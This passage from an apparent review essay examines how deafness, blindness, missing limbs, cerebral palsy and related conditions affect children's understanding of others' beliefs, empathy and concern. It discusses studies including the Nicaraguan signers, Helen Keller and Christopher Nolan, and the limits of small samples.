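The late signers were almost a year older than the native signers but did no better than hearing three-year-olds. Woolfe and colleagues then compared 12 children from each deaf group who had similar scores for their age on a test of sign language grammar. The gap was even larger, at 1.58 for the native signers against 0.17 for the late signers. In a second study, of 39 children, differences in planning and attention did not explain the gap either.

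These results are strong evidence that deafness alone does not delay theory of mind, but weaker evidence that conversation makes the difference, because the families differ in other ways. Deaf parents know how to get a deaf baby's attention and may be less upset by the diagnosis. Some children are deaf because of illness or premature birth, which can also damage the brain, but this is less common when deafness runs in the family. The two groups did about equally well on a test of spatial reasoning, though, so brain damage is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

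*Language and theory of mind* (Schick, Villiers and Hoffmeister, 2007) found a similar delay in a much larger group of 176 deaf children aged about four to eight. Those with hearing parents were behind whether they used speech or sign. Many eventually catch up on the basic task. *The development of theory of mind in deaf children* (Russell, Hosie and colleagues) tested deaf children aged 4 to 16 and found that significantly more of the 13- to 16-year-olds passed than of the younger children. This delay is much longer than the year or two usual in totally blind children.

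Martín, Figueroa and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Theory of Mind Development in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Individuals* that deaf children today may be less far behind because of earlier diagnosis and better hearing devices. But in a study of young adults described in *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, hearing participants understood sarcasm, double bluffs and second-order beliefs better than deaf participants, whether or not the deaf participants had cochlear implants. The few native signers did no better than the other deaf participants, which is some evidence against the view that early conversation is enough. However, the researchers included people who had answered the control questions wrongly, and the test was probably in written language, which many deaf people find harder than signing.

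### Grammar, conversation or the test itself?

Language could help a child understand false beliefs in more than one way. Some psychologists argue that before children can represent a false belief, they need to master sentences like "The boy thinks he has caught a fish", which can be true even if the boy has caught a boot. Others think children learn about minds from conversation in general. A father who asks "Where are my keys?" reveals that he wants the keys, does not know where they are and thinks somebody else might.

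Woolfe and colleagues favour conversation as the explanation, because children with similar grammar scores differed greatly. But their grammar test covered features such as negation and plurals, not sentences about what people think. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes research in which deaf children's vocabulary and their understanding of such sentences both predicted success on false-belief tasks, even those that needed very little language. Both explanations may therefore be partly right.

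Another possibility is that late signers understand false beliefs but have trouble showing it. *False belief understanding in deaf children* notes that some infants under two look at events as if they expect people to act on false beliefs, though psychologists disagree about what this means. If infants already have the concept, language might mainly help older children with the test questions.

In *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children with delayed exposure*, Richardson, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2020) looked for an effect of language in the brain by scanning deaf children who were first exposed to American Sign Language at ages up to seven, and children who had signed from birth. All signed fluently for their age by the time of the study. While the children watched signed stories, the right temporoparietal junction, a region that responds especially to other people's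 thoughts, was less selective in those who had started late. Their responses resembled those of younger children who had been using language for a similar length of time.

This suggests that early language affects how children think about minds as well as how they answer questions. But there were only 12 delayed signers. They got 80% of the false-belief questions right in the signed stories, compared with 82% for the native signers, so having a less selective brain region did not prevent them from understanding false beliefs.

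### Learning about minds as an adult

In Nicaragua, researchers can study people who lacked a full language for much longer. Until the late 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another and used home-made gestures with their families. When new schools brought them together, they created a simple sign system. Younger children who arrived in the 1980s and 1990s turned it into Nicaraguan Sign Language, with a full grammar and signs such as "know" and "think". The older signers had many more years of social experience but a more limited language.

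Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, tested people from both generations. They measured how often participants used signs for mental states when describing short videos, and asked them to complete a picture story similar to the one about Sally's marble. In the version that Scientific American describes, participants chose between a picture of a boy looking for a toy where he last saw it and one of him looking in its new place.

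The older signers used few mental-state signs and generally did not show that they understood false beliefs. Pyers and Senghas followed the participants for two years, and those whose language developed also got better at the false-belief task. They conclude that learning language drives the development of a mature theory of mind.

The improvement is better evidence than the difference between generations, because the same people changed, and adults are unlikely to have learned from two more years of ordinary life what they hadn't learned in the previous twenty. But people who learn more signs have probably also spent more time with good signers, who might have taught them about minds in other ways, for example by playing tricks on them.

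Morgan and Kegl tested 22 other deaf Nicaraguans aged 7 to 39, using the fishing picture and similar ones. Ten of the 11 who had begun to learn the language by the age of ten passed, but only four of the 11 who began later did, including one who had started at 29. Learning a language in childhood therefore makes passing much more likely, but some people can pass without having done so.

Participants also watched a cartoon about a man, Mr Koumal, who sees a rich woman drop a bundle of banknotes. A devil wants him to keep the money, an angel wants him to give it back, and a beggar takes it while Koumal is not looking. Morgan and Kegl counted how many of eight mental states each person mentioned when retelling the story. Early learners averaged 6.5 and late learners 5.6, a difference that could be due to chance. A 39-year-old who had started to sign at 33 failed the false-belief task but described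 seven of the eight mental states.

People who failed the false-belief task usually left out the woman's ignorance of her loss and the beggar's deception, but most could still describe some of the characters' wishes, doubts and decisions. This does not show whether they thought Mr Koumal should return the money, but it does suggest that someone who fails a false-belief test can understand a good deal about temptation. Morgan and Kegl add that the people who failed talked every day with those who passed, including about beliefs and desires.

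Some deaf adults in Nicaragua have never learned a conventional language. Gagne and Coppola (2017) conclude in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* that decades of watching other people had not taught these adults to understand false beliefs. Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018) report in *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* that such adults can still work out what someone else can see.

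Gagne and colleagues also tested 35 deaf young people in Peru. Nearly all passed a false-photograph task, in which someone photographs a scene, an object moves, and the participant has to say where the object is in the photograph. Few passed a false-belief task. Their difficulty was therefore specifically with beliefs, not with the idea of an out-of-date record. Conversation seems to matter more than seeing people for understanding false beliefs, since blind people who grow up with ordinary conversation usually pass false-belief tasks eventually, whereas many sighted people with little language do not.

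### Feeling with others, helping and judging

Deaf children do better on measures of emotional sharing than on measures of helping. *Empathy Development in Preschoolers With/Without Hearing Loss* followed Chinese children aged two to six, half of whom were deaf or hard of hearing. According to their parents, the deaf children shared other people's emotions and paid attention to their feelings as much as hearing children, but were less likely to help or comfort them.

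Netten, Rieffe and colleagues (2015), in *Low Empathy in Deaf and Hard of Hearing (Pre)Adolescents*, found something similar among children with an average age of almost 12. They compared 122 children who were deaf or hard of hearing, including 52 with cochlear implants, with 162 hearing children. The deaf and hard-of-hearing children recognised emotions about as well as the hearing children, but reported less understanding of other people's feelings and less motivation to help. They also watched more closely than the hearing children when the researchers acted out emotional incidents, but gave less support.

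The title's "low empathy" is too broad a description of the deaf children, who noticed distress and recognised emotions. A child who stares at an upset adult is hardly indifferent. She may not know what has happened, or whether the adult will understand her if she asks. Hearing children also pick up useful phrases by listening to adults comfort one another.

In Netten and colleagues' study, children who used sign or went to special schools scored lower on some measures than those who spoke or went to mainstream schools. Most deaf children who sign have hearing parents, so many of these children may have had little conversation in their early years. This, rather than signing itself, could explain their lower scores. A fair test of the role of conversation would need a separate group of native signers.

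The language used in a test may also affect how well children do on moral questions. In a 2020 study by Richardson and colleagues, native signers got 91% of the moral questions right after signed stories, compared with 70% for delayed signers. In a version with very little language, the scores were 73% and 74%. The delayed signers may have missed something in the signed stories about what the characters knew or intended. They probably did not have different values, because these would have affected both versions. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and a few children could have produced the difference.

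### Emotion in the brains of blind and deaf adults

Deaf people and blind people learn about emotions from very different evidence. *Abstract, modality-specific and experience-dependent coding of affect in the human brain* (Lettieri, Handjaras and colleagues, 2023) examines whether their brains still represent emotions in a similar way. The study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2024.

Lettieri and colleagues cut the film *101 Dalmatians* to about an hour. In a scanner, eleven people born blind listened to it and nine deaf people watched it without sound. Thirty people who could see and hear formed three more groups, which listened, watched or did both. Outside the scanner, 62 other volunteers reported what they were feeling from moment to moment, choosing from 15 emotions such as amusement, fear and contempt. The researchers then tested whether these reports could predict the scanned participants'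 brain activity.

In all five groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which Decety links to concern for others, varied with the reported emotions. A computer program could identify blind and deaf participants from activity elsewhere in the brain more accurately than chance, but it never used activity in this region to do so. The region's representation of emotions therefore seems to depend little on whether someone has ever seen or heard.

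When participants were tested individually, the relationship was significant in seven of the nine deaf people and four of the 11 blind people. All the emotion reports came from people who could see and hear, so the study could have missed feelings particular to the blind or deaf participants. *A modality-independent proto-organization of human multisensory areas*, which appears to describe the same participants, notes that one of the deaf people had not been deaf from birth.

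*Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system* (Ma and Kragel, 2026) offers some support, finding that the same region represented emotions similarly whether ordinary volunteers saw faces or read phrases. But *Modality-specific brain representations during automatic processing of face, voice and body expressions* found no shared code when participants were doing a task unrelated to emotion, and suggests that earlier positive results depended on asking people to identify emotions. Lettieri and colleagues asked people only to enjoy the film, which partly answers this objection, though its story, about stolen puppies, is hard to follow without thinking about feelings.

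A more serious difficulty is that the silent film had subtitles and the audio version had a narrator, so every group received much of the story in words. The similar brain activity may reflect how people understand emotions through language as much as how they do so without sight or hearing. All the participants could see or hear, but a press release on Medical Xpress (2024) concludes that the brain is wired to generate emotional meaning whether or not we can see or hear.

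### Children born deaf and blind

Children born deaf and blind cannot copy how other people look or sound when they feel an emotion. The psychologist Florence Goodenough described one of these children, a ten-year-old girl, in a 1932 paper reprinted in *Facial expression in children* (1972). Goodenough dropped a small doll down the neck of the girl's dress. The girl showed surprise, then annoyance as she struggled to reach it, and laughed when she got it out.

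The Austrian ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt later filmed several children born deaf and blind. They smiled when someone played with them and laughed during rough-and-tumble games. When angry, they frowned, clenched their teeth and stamped their feet. Some were wary of strangers, whom they recognised by smell or touch, and turned to familiar people instead.

The children might have learned these expressions by feeling other people's faces. Eibl-Eibesfeldt replied that he saw similar expressions in children whose arms were malformed because their mothers had taken thalidomide during pregnancy. These children could not easily explore a face with their hands. Adults may also have encouraged smiling with cuddles, but they are unlikely to have encouraged a child to clench her teeth and stamp.

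The films are good evidence that some basic expressions develop without examples to copy. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because Eibl-Eibesfeldt filmed only a few children and chose which moments to describe. Laughter during a game also shows that a child enjoys company, but not whether she minds when her playmate gets hurt.

### Helen Keller's doll

Helen Keller wrote that she had hurt others before she had language, but she lost her sight and hearing through illness at 19 months, after she had seen her parents' faces and begun to say a few words. Anne Sullivan began teaching her to spell words with her fingers when Keller was six.

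In *The Story of My Life* (1903), Keller describes a morning when Sullivan was trying to teach her the word "doll". Keller lost patience and smashed her new doll on the floor. "Neither sorrow nor regret followed my passionate outburst," she writes, and adds that she had not loved the doll. Later that day, Sullivan held her hand under running water and spelled "water" into it, and Keller suddenly understood that things have names. Back at the house, she remembered the doll and tried to put the pieces back together. She cried, and says that she felt repentance and sorrow for the first time.

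If the story is accurate, language may have made repentance possible within hours, which seems too soon for Keller to have learned about right and wrong from conversation. Understanding names may have made her think of the doll as a particular thing she had destroyed. Or she may have been in a better mood and suddenly valued everything connected with her lesson. Either way, a child can be indifferent to a broken toy and still care about a person.

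Another passage in the book makes the contrast less clear. Keller recalls that before she had language, she knew that her kicks hurt her nurse, Ella, and that when her temper passed she had "a feeling akin to regret". She therefore seems to have felt some form of regret before she had words, although she could not remember it ever stopping her from doing the same thing again.

Keller wrote this as a student in her early twenties. John Macy, who edited the book, warned that some of her childhood memories were idealised versions of what her teacher and others had told her later. She had also read widely by then, and a moral awakening makes a better story than a gradual change. Her account is valuable because she remembered having almost no language, but it cannot establish when she first felt guilt.

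### What develops before language

Keller's attachment to her mother is easier to accept, because it shows in ordinary details and does not depend on a dramatic turning point. She had a few home-made signs, and when people did not understand them she raged until she was exhausted. If her mother was nearby, Keller crept into her arms.

Studies of deaf toddlers also suggest that attachment needs little shared language. In 1990, Amy Lederberg and Caryl Mobley compared 41 toddlers with hearing loss and 41 hearing toddlers, all with hearing mothers. The two groups were about equally likely to be securely attached, even though the deaf toddlers and their mothers often failed to understand each other. Like Fraiberg's observations of blind babies, this result fits both Steven Byrnes's model and the allostasis account.

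The origins of guilt are less certain. Hearing children under two often look upset when an adult leads them to believe they have broken something precious. They can say little at that age, but they have heard people talk since birth, so their reaction does not show what a child would feel without language. Keller's memory of Ella is some evidence that a child without language can at least regret hurting someone when she can feel the harm through physical contact, as in a kick or a struggle.

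Language probably matters more for harms that a child cannot perceive. Before she had language, Keller could feel Ella flinch, but she could not have known that Ella was still hurt the next day, or had hidden a bruise from her mother. Nobody could easily have explained to her that a promise still counts when breaking it would upset nobody. A child with language can learn about absent people and the reasons for a rule, and can discuss what she did yesterday. She can also find out that somebody who hurt her had made an innocent mistake, a kind of fact that late signers often miss.

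## Born without limbs or with lifelong paralysis

A child born without arms cannot hug anyone in the usual way, and a child with severe paralysis may be unable to hand over a toy, point at a dog or follow a parent into the next room. Piaget thought that babies come to understand the world by acting on it, for example by grasping things, dropping them and crawling after them. If babies learn about people in the same way, children who can do little of this should find other people harder to understand. Simulation theory has a similar implication. If we understand other people's movements by drawing on our own, someone who has never waved should find it harder to make sense of a wave.

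### Seeing pain in a limb one has never had

Lisa Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2012) scanned a woman born without arms or legs, and 13 women with typical bodies, while they watched short videos. Some videos showed an injection into a body part the woman has, and others into one she lacks. The rest showed hands, feet and mouths doing everyday things, such as picking up an object or eating.

When the woman saw another person's pain in a body part she has, sensory and motor areas of her brain contributed most to the response. When the pain was in a limb she lacks, she relied more on areas that people use to reason about others. *Pain suffering and the self* similarly distinguishes understanding another person's pain by resonance from understanding it by inference.

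Resonance is the kind of sharing that simulation theory describes. In inference, the observer first works out what the needle means for the other person. These are different ways of understanding the pain, but she may end up upset and wanting to help through either, so which one she uses is weak evidence of how much she cares.

The woman also had less to infer than people who have never felt pain, because she knew what pain was like and only had to imagine it somewhere else, as most of us do when we see a cat's tail caught in a door. Her responses fit the placebo experiments of Hartmann and colleagues, which suggested that observers may share how bad an injury feels but not where it hurts. But she was only one person, and the researchers did not test whether she would act to spare someone the injection.

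The woman's responses to the videos of everyday actions were less expected. She can hold an object between her chin and the stump of her upper arm. When she watched a hand do something that she could do in her own way, the brain areas that control her movements responded strongly. When the action was impossible for her, areas involved in reasoning responded as well. *Aplasics Born without Hands Mirror the Goal of Hand Actions* (Gazzola, van der Worp and colleagues, 2007) had already reported that people born without hands respond to hand actions with the areas that control their feet. Simulation theorists could therefore say that observers simulate the goal of an action and can do so with any part of the body.

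### Recognising actions one cannot perform

Gilles Vannuscorps, who led the study of facial paralysis described earlier, has also tested five people born with missing or very short arms. *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2016) reports the eight experiments they completed. Despite some variation, the participants perceived, predicted, understood and remembered arm actions as efficiently as people with typical arms.

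People tend to see a moving arm slightly ahead of where it really is, unless the joints could not comfortably bend that far. The participants had the same bias despite never having had arms, so they had probably learned what arms can do by watching them. Simulation theorists had instead taken the bias as a sign that observers use their own motor system to predict the movement.

Only two of the five had no hands. The other three had some fingers, and one of them had hands that worked normally but were attached a few centimetres below the shoulders. The strongest evidence therefore comes from the two without hands. In one experiment, participants watched clips of an actress miming actions such as playing the guitar. The clips started at a third of a second and gradually got longer. All five, including the two without hands, recognised the actions as early as the comparison group did.

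The brain may also represent limbs that never developed. Funk, Brugger and Shiffrar (2005) cite estimates that 10 to 20% of people born without limbs feel phantom ones. *An Overview of the Body Schema and Body Image* describes an experiment with two people born without arms. Only the one who had phantom sensations perceived arm movements in the usual way. This suggests that people may need some representation of arms in the brain to perceive arm movements normally. However, none of Vannuscorps and Caramazza's participants had ever felt a phantom limb, and they still had the usual bias. Both studies were very small, and they tested different aspects of perception.

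#### Arms made of dots

Vannuscorps and Caramazza later changed their minds about part of their conclusion. One of their original experiments used films that showed only 12 moving dots marking an actor's head and main joints. Three of the five participants were unusually poor at recognising arm actions in these films, but the other two did well, so the researchers concluded that sight alone was enough even in such difficult conditions. They tested three more people, one of whom also lacked legs, for *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023). The table compares the participants with 27 people who had typical limbs.

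| Test | Born without typical arms | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Arm actions shown as dots (median out of 20) | 10 | 14 |
| Other actions, such as walking backwards, shown as dots (median out of 20) | 18 | 17 |
| The same arm actions in ordinary video (mean out of 20) | 19.9 | 19.5 |

The figures for the dots leave out the participant without legs, who did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action.

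Vannuscorps and Caramazza now think people recognise familiar actions by sight, but that their own motor system helps somewhat when an action is hard to make out. An observer might mentally copy the movement to remember it for a few more seconds, much as people repeat a phone number to themselves. This would also explain why people born without arms are worse at remembering meaningless hand postures.

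Another possibility is that someone who never casts a fishing line has less reason to notice exactly how the elbow moves, and so has a vaguer visual memory to match with the dots. The three new participants also took the tests online, whereas the comparison group took them in the laboratory, but this difference in setting does not easily explain why most participants had trouble only with arms.

*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes a test that shows a similar pattern. Participants see a picture of a hand and decide whether it is a left or right hand. They take longer when their own hand would be hard to put in that position, which suggests that they imagine moving it. According to Vannuscorps and Caramazza, people born without arms do as well as others with simple postures, but a study of people born with one undeveloped hand found atypical results with more complicated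 ones.

#### What people with typical arms do

As with facial expressions, people with typical bodies may still use simulation for tasks that others can manage without it. *Visual adaptation dominates bimodal visual-motor action adaptation* makes this point in response to the 2016 results, and its experiment suggests that people's own movements can affect how they classify an action they see, although visual information had much more influence.

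Vannuscorps and Caramazza accept that people born without arms may have developed unusually efficient vision to compensate. As evidence against this, they cite J.R., a patient who grew up with a typical body and gradually lost the ability to carry out actions as a disease damaged the movement areas of his brain. Over three years, he continued to recognise other people's actions as quickly and accurately as comparison participants did. He presumably had little chance to develop a new way of recognising them, so his case suggests that typical adults do not need simulation for familiar actions either.

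They also answer the idea that observers simulate goals with other parts of the body. The brain can match a hand picking up a cup to the foot movements the observer would use for the same purpose only after it has recognised that somebody is picking up a cup. The brain's foot areas therefore respond too late to explain recognition, though they might still help the observer imagine what the action is like.

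The studies of people born without arms tested perception and did not measure empathy, attachment or concern for others. Researchers have done more to study how children with severe cerebral palsy understand other minds.

### Children who can neither speak nor move much

Cerebral palsy results from damage to the developing brain, usually before or around birth. In severe cases, a child cannot walk, use their hands for most purposes or speak clearly, but may understand much of what others say. Many of these children communicate by pointing with a finger or their eyes to pictures, symbols or letters on a board or screen.

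*Aided communication, mind understanding and co-construction of meaning* (Stadskleiv, Batorowicz and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier research on how such children understand beliefs. In one study, six of 14 children with cerebral palsy passed false-belief tasks, compared with 13 of 14 typically developing children of similar non-verbal mental age. The children with cerebral palsy were aged 5 to 15 and used Blissymbols, a set of written symbols that stand for ideas. Those who failed were less able to express themselves with the symbols, which was the only difference the researchers found between them and those who passed.

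Falkman (2005), in *Communicating Your Way to a Theory of Mind*, followed children with cerebral palsy and severe speech impairment who were five to seven years old at the start. Their theory of mind developed in the usual order but was severely delayed. Their limited movement could explain the delay, but so could a lack of conversation or the brain injury.

#### Too little conversation

Falkman also tested deaf children with hearing families who had begun to sign early. These children could move normally, but they were behind in theory of mind, as were the children with cerebral palsy, who could hear. Limited conversation was the most obvious thing the two groups had in common.

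In an example from Stadskleiv and colleagues, a child pointed to the symbol for bread, and an adult asked whether the child was hungry. The child then pointed to the symbol for green, meaning that the bread was mouldy. When a simple remark takes this much work, a child is unlikely to have many discussions about who knew what and who was only pretending. Adults may also take over the conversation by asking one yes-or-no question after another. The child may hear people talk all day but hardly ever choose the subject. If this is why theory of mind develops late, children need to take part in conversations as well as hear them.

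Stadskleiv and colleagues studied how children make themselves understood. They tested 71 children from 14 countries who communicated with symbols or spelling, 61 of whom had cerebral palsy, and 40 children who could speak. Each child had to describe a drawing, without naming it, so that a parent, a professional or a friend could guess what it was. One girl pointed to the symbols for animal, brown and big, and her teacher guessed that it was a horse.

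Pairs with a speaking child solved 93% of the items, compared with 64% for the other pairs. Children who used symbols or spelling took over three minutes per item on average, while speaking children took less than one, and they gave fewer clues. But about 40% of their clues were precise, such as what kind of thing the item was or what people do with it. The share was almost the same for speaking children, so the two groups seem to have been about equally good at choosing helpful clues.

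The researchers nevertheless interpret the results as a sign of delayed understanding of other minds, partly because older children in this group did better than younger ones with similar language comprehension and reasoning. This is possible, but the task measures how well children can get a message across as well as how well they understand what a listener needs to know. Children who could spell did better than those who used symbols, perhaps because spelling let them say whatever they liked. They also understood language better, which could explain the difference instead.

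#### Brain injury and the wrong kind of test

Injury to the brain could explain part of the delay. The children in Stadskleiv and colleagues' study had no known intellectual disability, but those who used symbols or spelling scored 1.4 standard deviations below the norm on a test of non-verbal reasoning, while the speaking children scored 0.7 above it. A gap that large makes it hard to attribute the difference in success to speech or movement. Another study they cite found that, among children skilled at using Blissymbols, theory of mind was related to non-verbal intelligence and working memory but not to language. Most of those children also used speech and manual signs, so they may all have had enough conversation that having more made little difference.

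Some children may understand beliefs but be unable to show it. In *Theory of mind in children with severe speech and physical impairments* (Dahlgren, 2010), children with these impairments did worse than others of the same mental age on the more verbal of two tasks, but the difference on the less verbal one was not significant. This is weak evidence that the less verbal task was fairer, because a small study can easily miss a real difference.

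*Assessing true and false belief in young children with cerebral palsy* (2012) tracked where children looked, so they did not need to speak or point. The participants included four children with paralysis of all four limbs and little or no speech. They watched scenes in which someone had a true or false belief, and the researchers inferred from their gaze where the children expected that person to act. All four looked in the right place when the belief was true, but only one did when it was false. That child may have understood false beliefs despite having very little experience of acting on the world, though one child in four could have looked in the right place by luck.

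Studying children with spinal muscular atrophy would be a clearer test of whether movement matters. The condition destroys nerve cells that control the muscles, but most children with it develop normal intelligence, and many can talk. If children who had been severely weak since infancy passed false-belief tasks at the usual age, limited movement would be unlikely to explain the delay in children with cerebral palsy.

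*The Impact of Limited Previous Motor Experience on Action Possibility Judgments* tested people with spinal muscular atrophy on movements rather than beliefs. Participants predicted how long movements would take, and their predicted times increased with difficulty in the same way as those of people without the condition. The paper suggests that they were simulating the movements. Vannuscorps and Caramazza drew almost the opposite conclusion from normal performance in people who had never made the movements they were judging. A simpler explanation is that people learn from watching others which movements take longer, such as threading a needle compared with picking up a cup.

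Research on children with cerebral palsy has concentrated on their understanding of beliefs and their communication, and little of it has examined whether they care about others. As with Möbius syndrome, ordinary tests would underestimate their concern, here because helping often means fetching or carrying something. A girl who cannot bring her brother a plaster for his knee might still show concern by looking from his knee to their mother until somebody notices.

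### Christopher Nolan

Steven Byrnes cites the Irish poet Christopher Nolan as evidence against the idea that a mind needs a whole body to develop. Nolan was deprived of oxygen at birth in 1965 and had severe cerebral palsy. He could not speak or control his arms or legs. When he was 11, a drug gave him enough control of his neck to type with a pointer attached to his forehead, while his mother steadied his head. He published a book of poems, *Dam-Burst of Dreams*, at 15. His memoir, *Under the Eye of the Clock*, won Britain's Whitbread Book of the Year award for 1987.

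Nolan told his life story in the third person, as that of a boy called Joseph Meehan, which required him to think about how he looked to others. He later wrote a novel, *The Banyan Tree*, about an elderly farm widow waiting for her youngest son to come home. Either book would be hard to write without a good understanding of what other people think and feel. Nolan had never walked, dressed himself or picked anything up, so a person can evidently gain this understanding without a typical history of physical action. His success is more impressive because his brain injury could have harmed his understanding as well as his movement.

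His books are less informative about his concern for others, since a novelist can describe a lonely woman perceptively without caring much about the people around him. They also don't show how most children with his condition develop. Publishers and prize judges chose him because he wrote unusually well, and a child with the same paralysis but an ordinary gift for language might have taken much longer to learn about other minds. Nobody seems to have given him standard tests of empathy or theory of mind as a child, so he too may have developed these abilities late.

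Nolan could also see, hear and feel pain and touch, and his family talked and read to him. Long before he could type, they learned to understand what he meant from his eyes and small movements. He could therefore ask for things, refuse them and make people laugh, though others had to do the lifting and carrying. His life is good evidence that a child can develop morally and socially without most voluntary movement, but much weaker evidence about a child who cannot get other people to respond at all.

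## The cases compared

No known condition of this kind eliminates concern for others. People who have never felt pain score normally on an empathy questionnaire, Kim has kept friends for more than twenty years without a sense of touch, and deaf children share other people's emotions about as much as hearing children do. But researchers have asked different questions about each group and have not measured concern directly in most groups. The table's last column gives the number of people with the condition in the largest relevant study.

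| Condition | Channel lost | Main channels left | Delayed or reduced | Normal | Not measured | Largest sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insensitivity to pain | Pain; often smell; sometimes pleasant touch | Sight, hearing, most touch | Ratings of accidents without the victim's face or voice | Ratings of described injuries and pained faces; empathy questionnaire | Helping; moral values; development in childhood | 13 |
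| Absence of touch | Touch, pain, temperature, limb position, nearly all taste | Sight, hearing, balance, some smell | Nothing clearly social, though anxiety is high | Intelligence, rapport, lasting friendships | Standard tests of empathy, theory of mind and moral reasoning | 1 |
| Möbius syndrome | Facial movement; often sideways eye movement | Sight, touch, pain, usually hearing | Detection of faint expressions; friendships | Recognition of most clear expressions | Concern; attachment; moral judgement | 37 |
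| Blindness | Sight | Hearing, touch, smell, pain | False beliefs, by a year or two; some moral reasoning | Attachment; adult reasoning about beliefs | Helping and comforting | 166, many with some sight |
| Deafness without early sign language | Hearing and most conversation | Sight, touch, smell, pain | False beliefs, often by many years; helping | Attachment; emotional sharing | Moral values in any detail | 176, including native signers |
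| Deafness with blindness | Sight and hearing | Touch, smell, pain | Language | Basic expressions; preference for familiar people | Concern; theory of mind | A few children on film |
| Missing limbs | Movement and feeling in those limbs | All other senses | Recognition of arm actions shown as dots | Recognition of everyday actions | Concern; attachment; theory of mind | 8, over two studies |
| Severe cerebral palsy | Speech and most voluntary movement | Usually all the senses | False beliefs | Choice of helpful clues in a guessing game | Concern; attachment | 61 |

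### Where the difficulties lie

People in each group have the most trouble when they need information that the sense or movement they lack would have supplied. Blind children are a year or two late in understanding that people can hold false beliefs, and deaf children who miss early conversation are delayed much longer. People born without pain underestimate how much an accident hurt someone when they have to judge from the event alone.

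These are mostly failures to notice or understand, and people who fail in these ways may still want to help. The pattern is hard to reconcile with strong simulation theory and with the claim that attachment requires touch, but it is consistent with the other accounts.

Concern for other people seems to survive these different losses, and there are several possible explanations. Several channels may support the same drive to care about people. The drive may depend on the brain and hardly at all on any particular sense organ. Reasoning and language may make up for what is missing. Or the studies may be too small, and their measures too coarse, to reveal a deficit. More than one of these explanations could be true.

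### Small studies and willing volunteers

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, which they call 80% power, and no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference that does not exist. The smallest difference that meets this standard, in standard deviations, is roughly:

smallest difference = 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups. The 2.8 is 1.96, from the two-sided 5% limit on false alarms, plus 0.84, from the 80% chance of success. Very small groups need slightly more than the formula gives.

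A study with 37 people in each group, like the largest study of Möbius syndrome, can reliably detect a difference of about 0.66 standard deviations or more. The threshold rises to about 1.0 with 11 people against 33, as in De Stefani and Sessa's study of emotional intensity, and to about 1.2 with 12 people in each group, which is close to the size of the brain-imaging study of people without pain. A difference of 1.2 is large, since it means the average person in the lower group scores below about 88% of the higher group.

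With 12 patients, even an unlimited comparison group of people without the condition would lower the smallest detectable deficit only to about 0.8. To detect a deficit of 0.38, the average for expression recognition in Möbius syndrome, researchers would need about 110 people in each group. The United Kingdom has fewer than 30 known people with congenital insensitivity to pain.

Imprecise measures make differences look smaller still. Suppose 70% of the variation in a questionnaire's scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is noise. A true gap of 0.5 standard deviations would then appear as 0.5 × √0.7, or about 0.42.

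Netten and colleagues ran one of the few larger studies, with enough children to detect a gap of about 0.34, and found that deaf children reported less motivation to help than hearing children. Whatever the cause, a study of a dozen people with some other condition could miss a gap of that size, so ordinary scores from so few people are weak evidence that the condition has no effect.

A small sample can also miss a minority who do badly. If one in ten people with a condition had very little concern for others, a random sample of 12 would include none of them 28% of the time (0.9¹²). If those people were half as likely as the others to volunteer, the chance of missing them all would rise to 52%.

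Selection of this kind is probably common. Participants have to understand the instructions, travel to a laboratory and spend hours helping a stranger with research. Researchers often exclude children with low language or memory scores. Parents who bring a child to a study may also be more devoted than average, or less exhausted. The best-known individuals are even more unusual, since Kim has a law degree and Christopher Nolan won a major literary prize.

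Even so, one person who was born without a channel and still shows concern for others is enough to refute the claim that the channel is necessary for concern. A condition that abolished concern would also produce a gap of several standard deviations, which researchers could detect with a dozen people if they measured concern well. But for most of the groups, the evidence doesn't rule out a moderate reduction in concern, or a serious one in some people.

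### Can one channel replace another?

If several channels feed one drive, losing two should usually do more harm than losing one, and at some point too few should remain to sustain it. Kim could not feel pain, touch or temperature and could taste almost nothing, but she could see and hear, and she formed lasting friendships. The children whom Eibl-Eibesfeldt filmed could neither see nor hear, but they had the senses that Kim lacked, and some of them recognised familiar people by touch or smell and turned to them. Nobody seems to have described a child who lacked touch, sight and hearing together, so we do not know whether there is a point at which too few channels remain.

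One channel can replace another better for some purposes than for others. A baby can perhaps become attached through almost any channel that lets somebody respond to them. A blind girl can hear that her father is pleased, but she cannot easily find out by touch or sound what he is looking at across the room. An understanding of false beliefs seems to depend heavily on language. Decades of watching other people did not make up for the lack of conversation in the Nicaraguan adults who had never learned a conventional language.

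Reasoning and language explain some of the other findings well. For example, blind children with larger vocabularies did better on false-belief tasks. But working out that someone is suffering does not explain why a person cares, and some people seem to reason fairly well about others' feelings without caring much about them. Deaf toddlers also become attached to their mothers even when they share hardly any language, so language is unlikely to be the source of that bond.

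### Intact senses and reduced concern

Bodily signals such as pain may not be enough to produce concern for others. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* compared 15 injured people, all in chronic pain, with 15 uninjured people. On a scale of concern for others, the injured group averaged 16.7 and the uninjured group 20.4. Those who found their long-term pain most unpleasant tended to report the least concern. The groups were very small, and the study measured adults' sympathy, not how sympathy develops.

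Psychopathy, a better-known contrast, is a set of personality traits that includes callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation of others and poor impulse control. Most people have these traits to some degree. Clinicians often assess prisoners with the Hare Psychopathy Checklist, which has 20 items worth up to two points each, and commonly set the threshold for psychopathy at 25 or 30.

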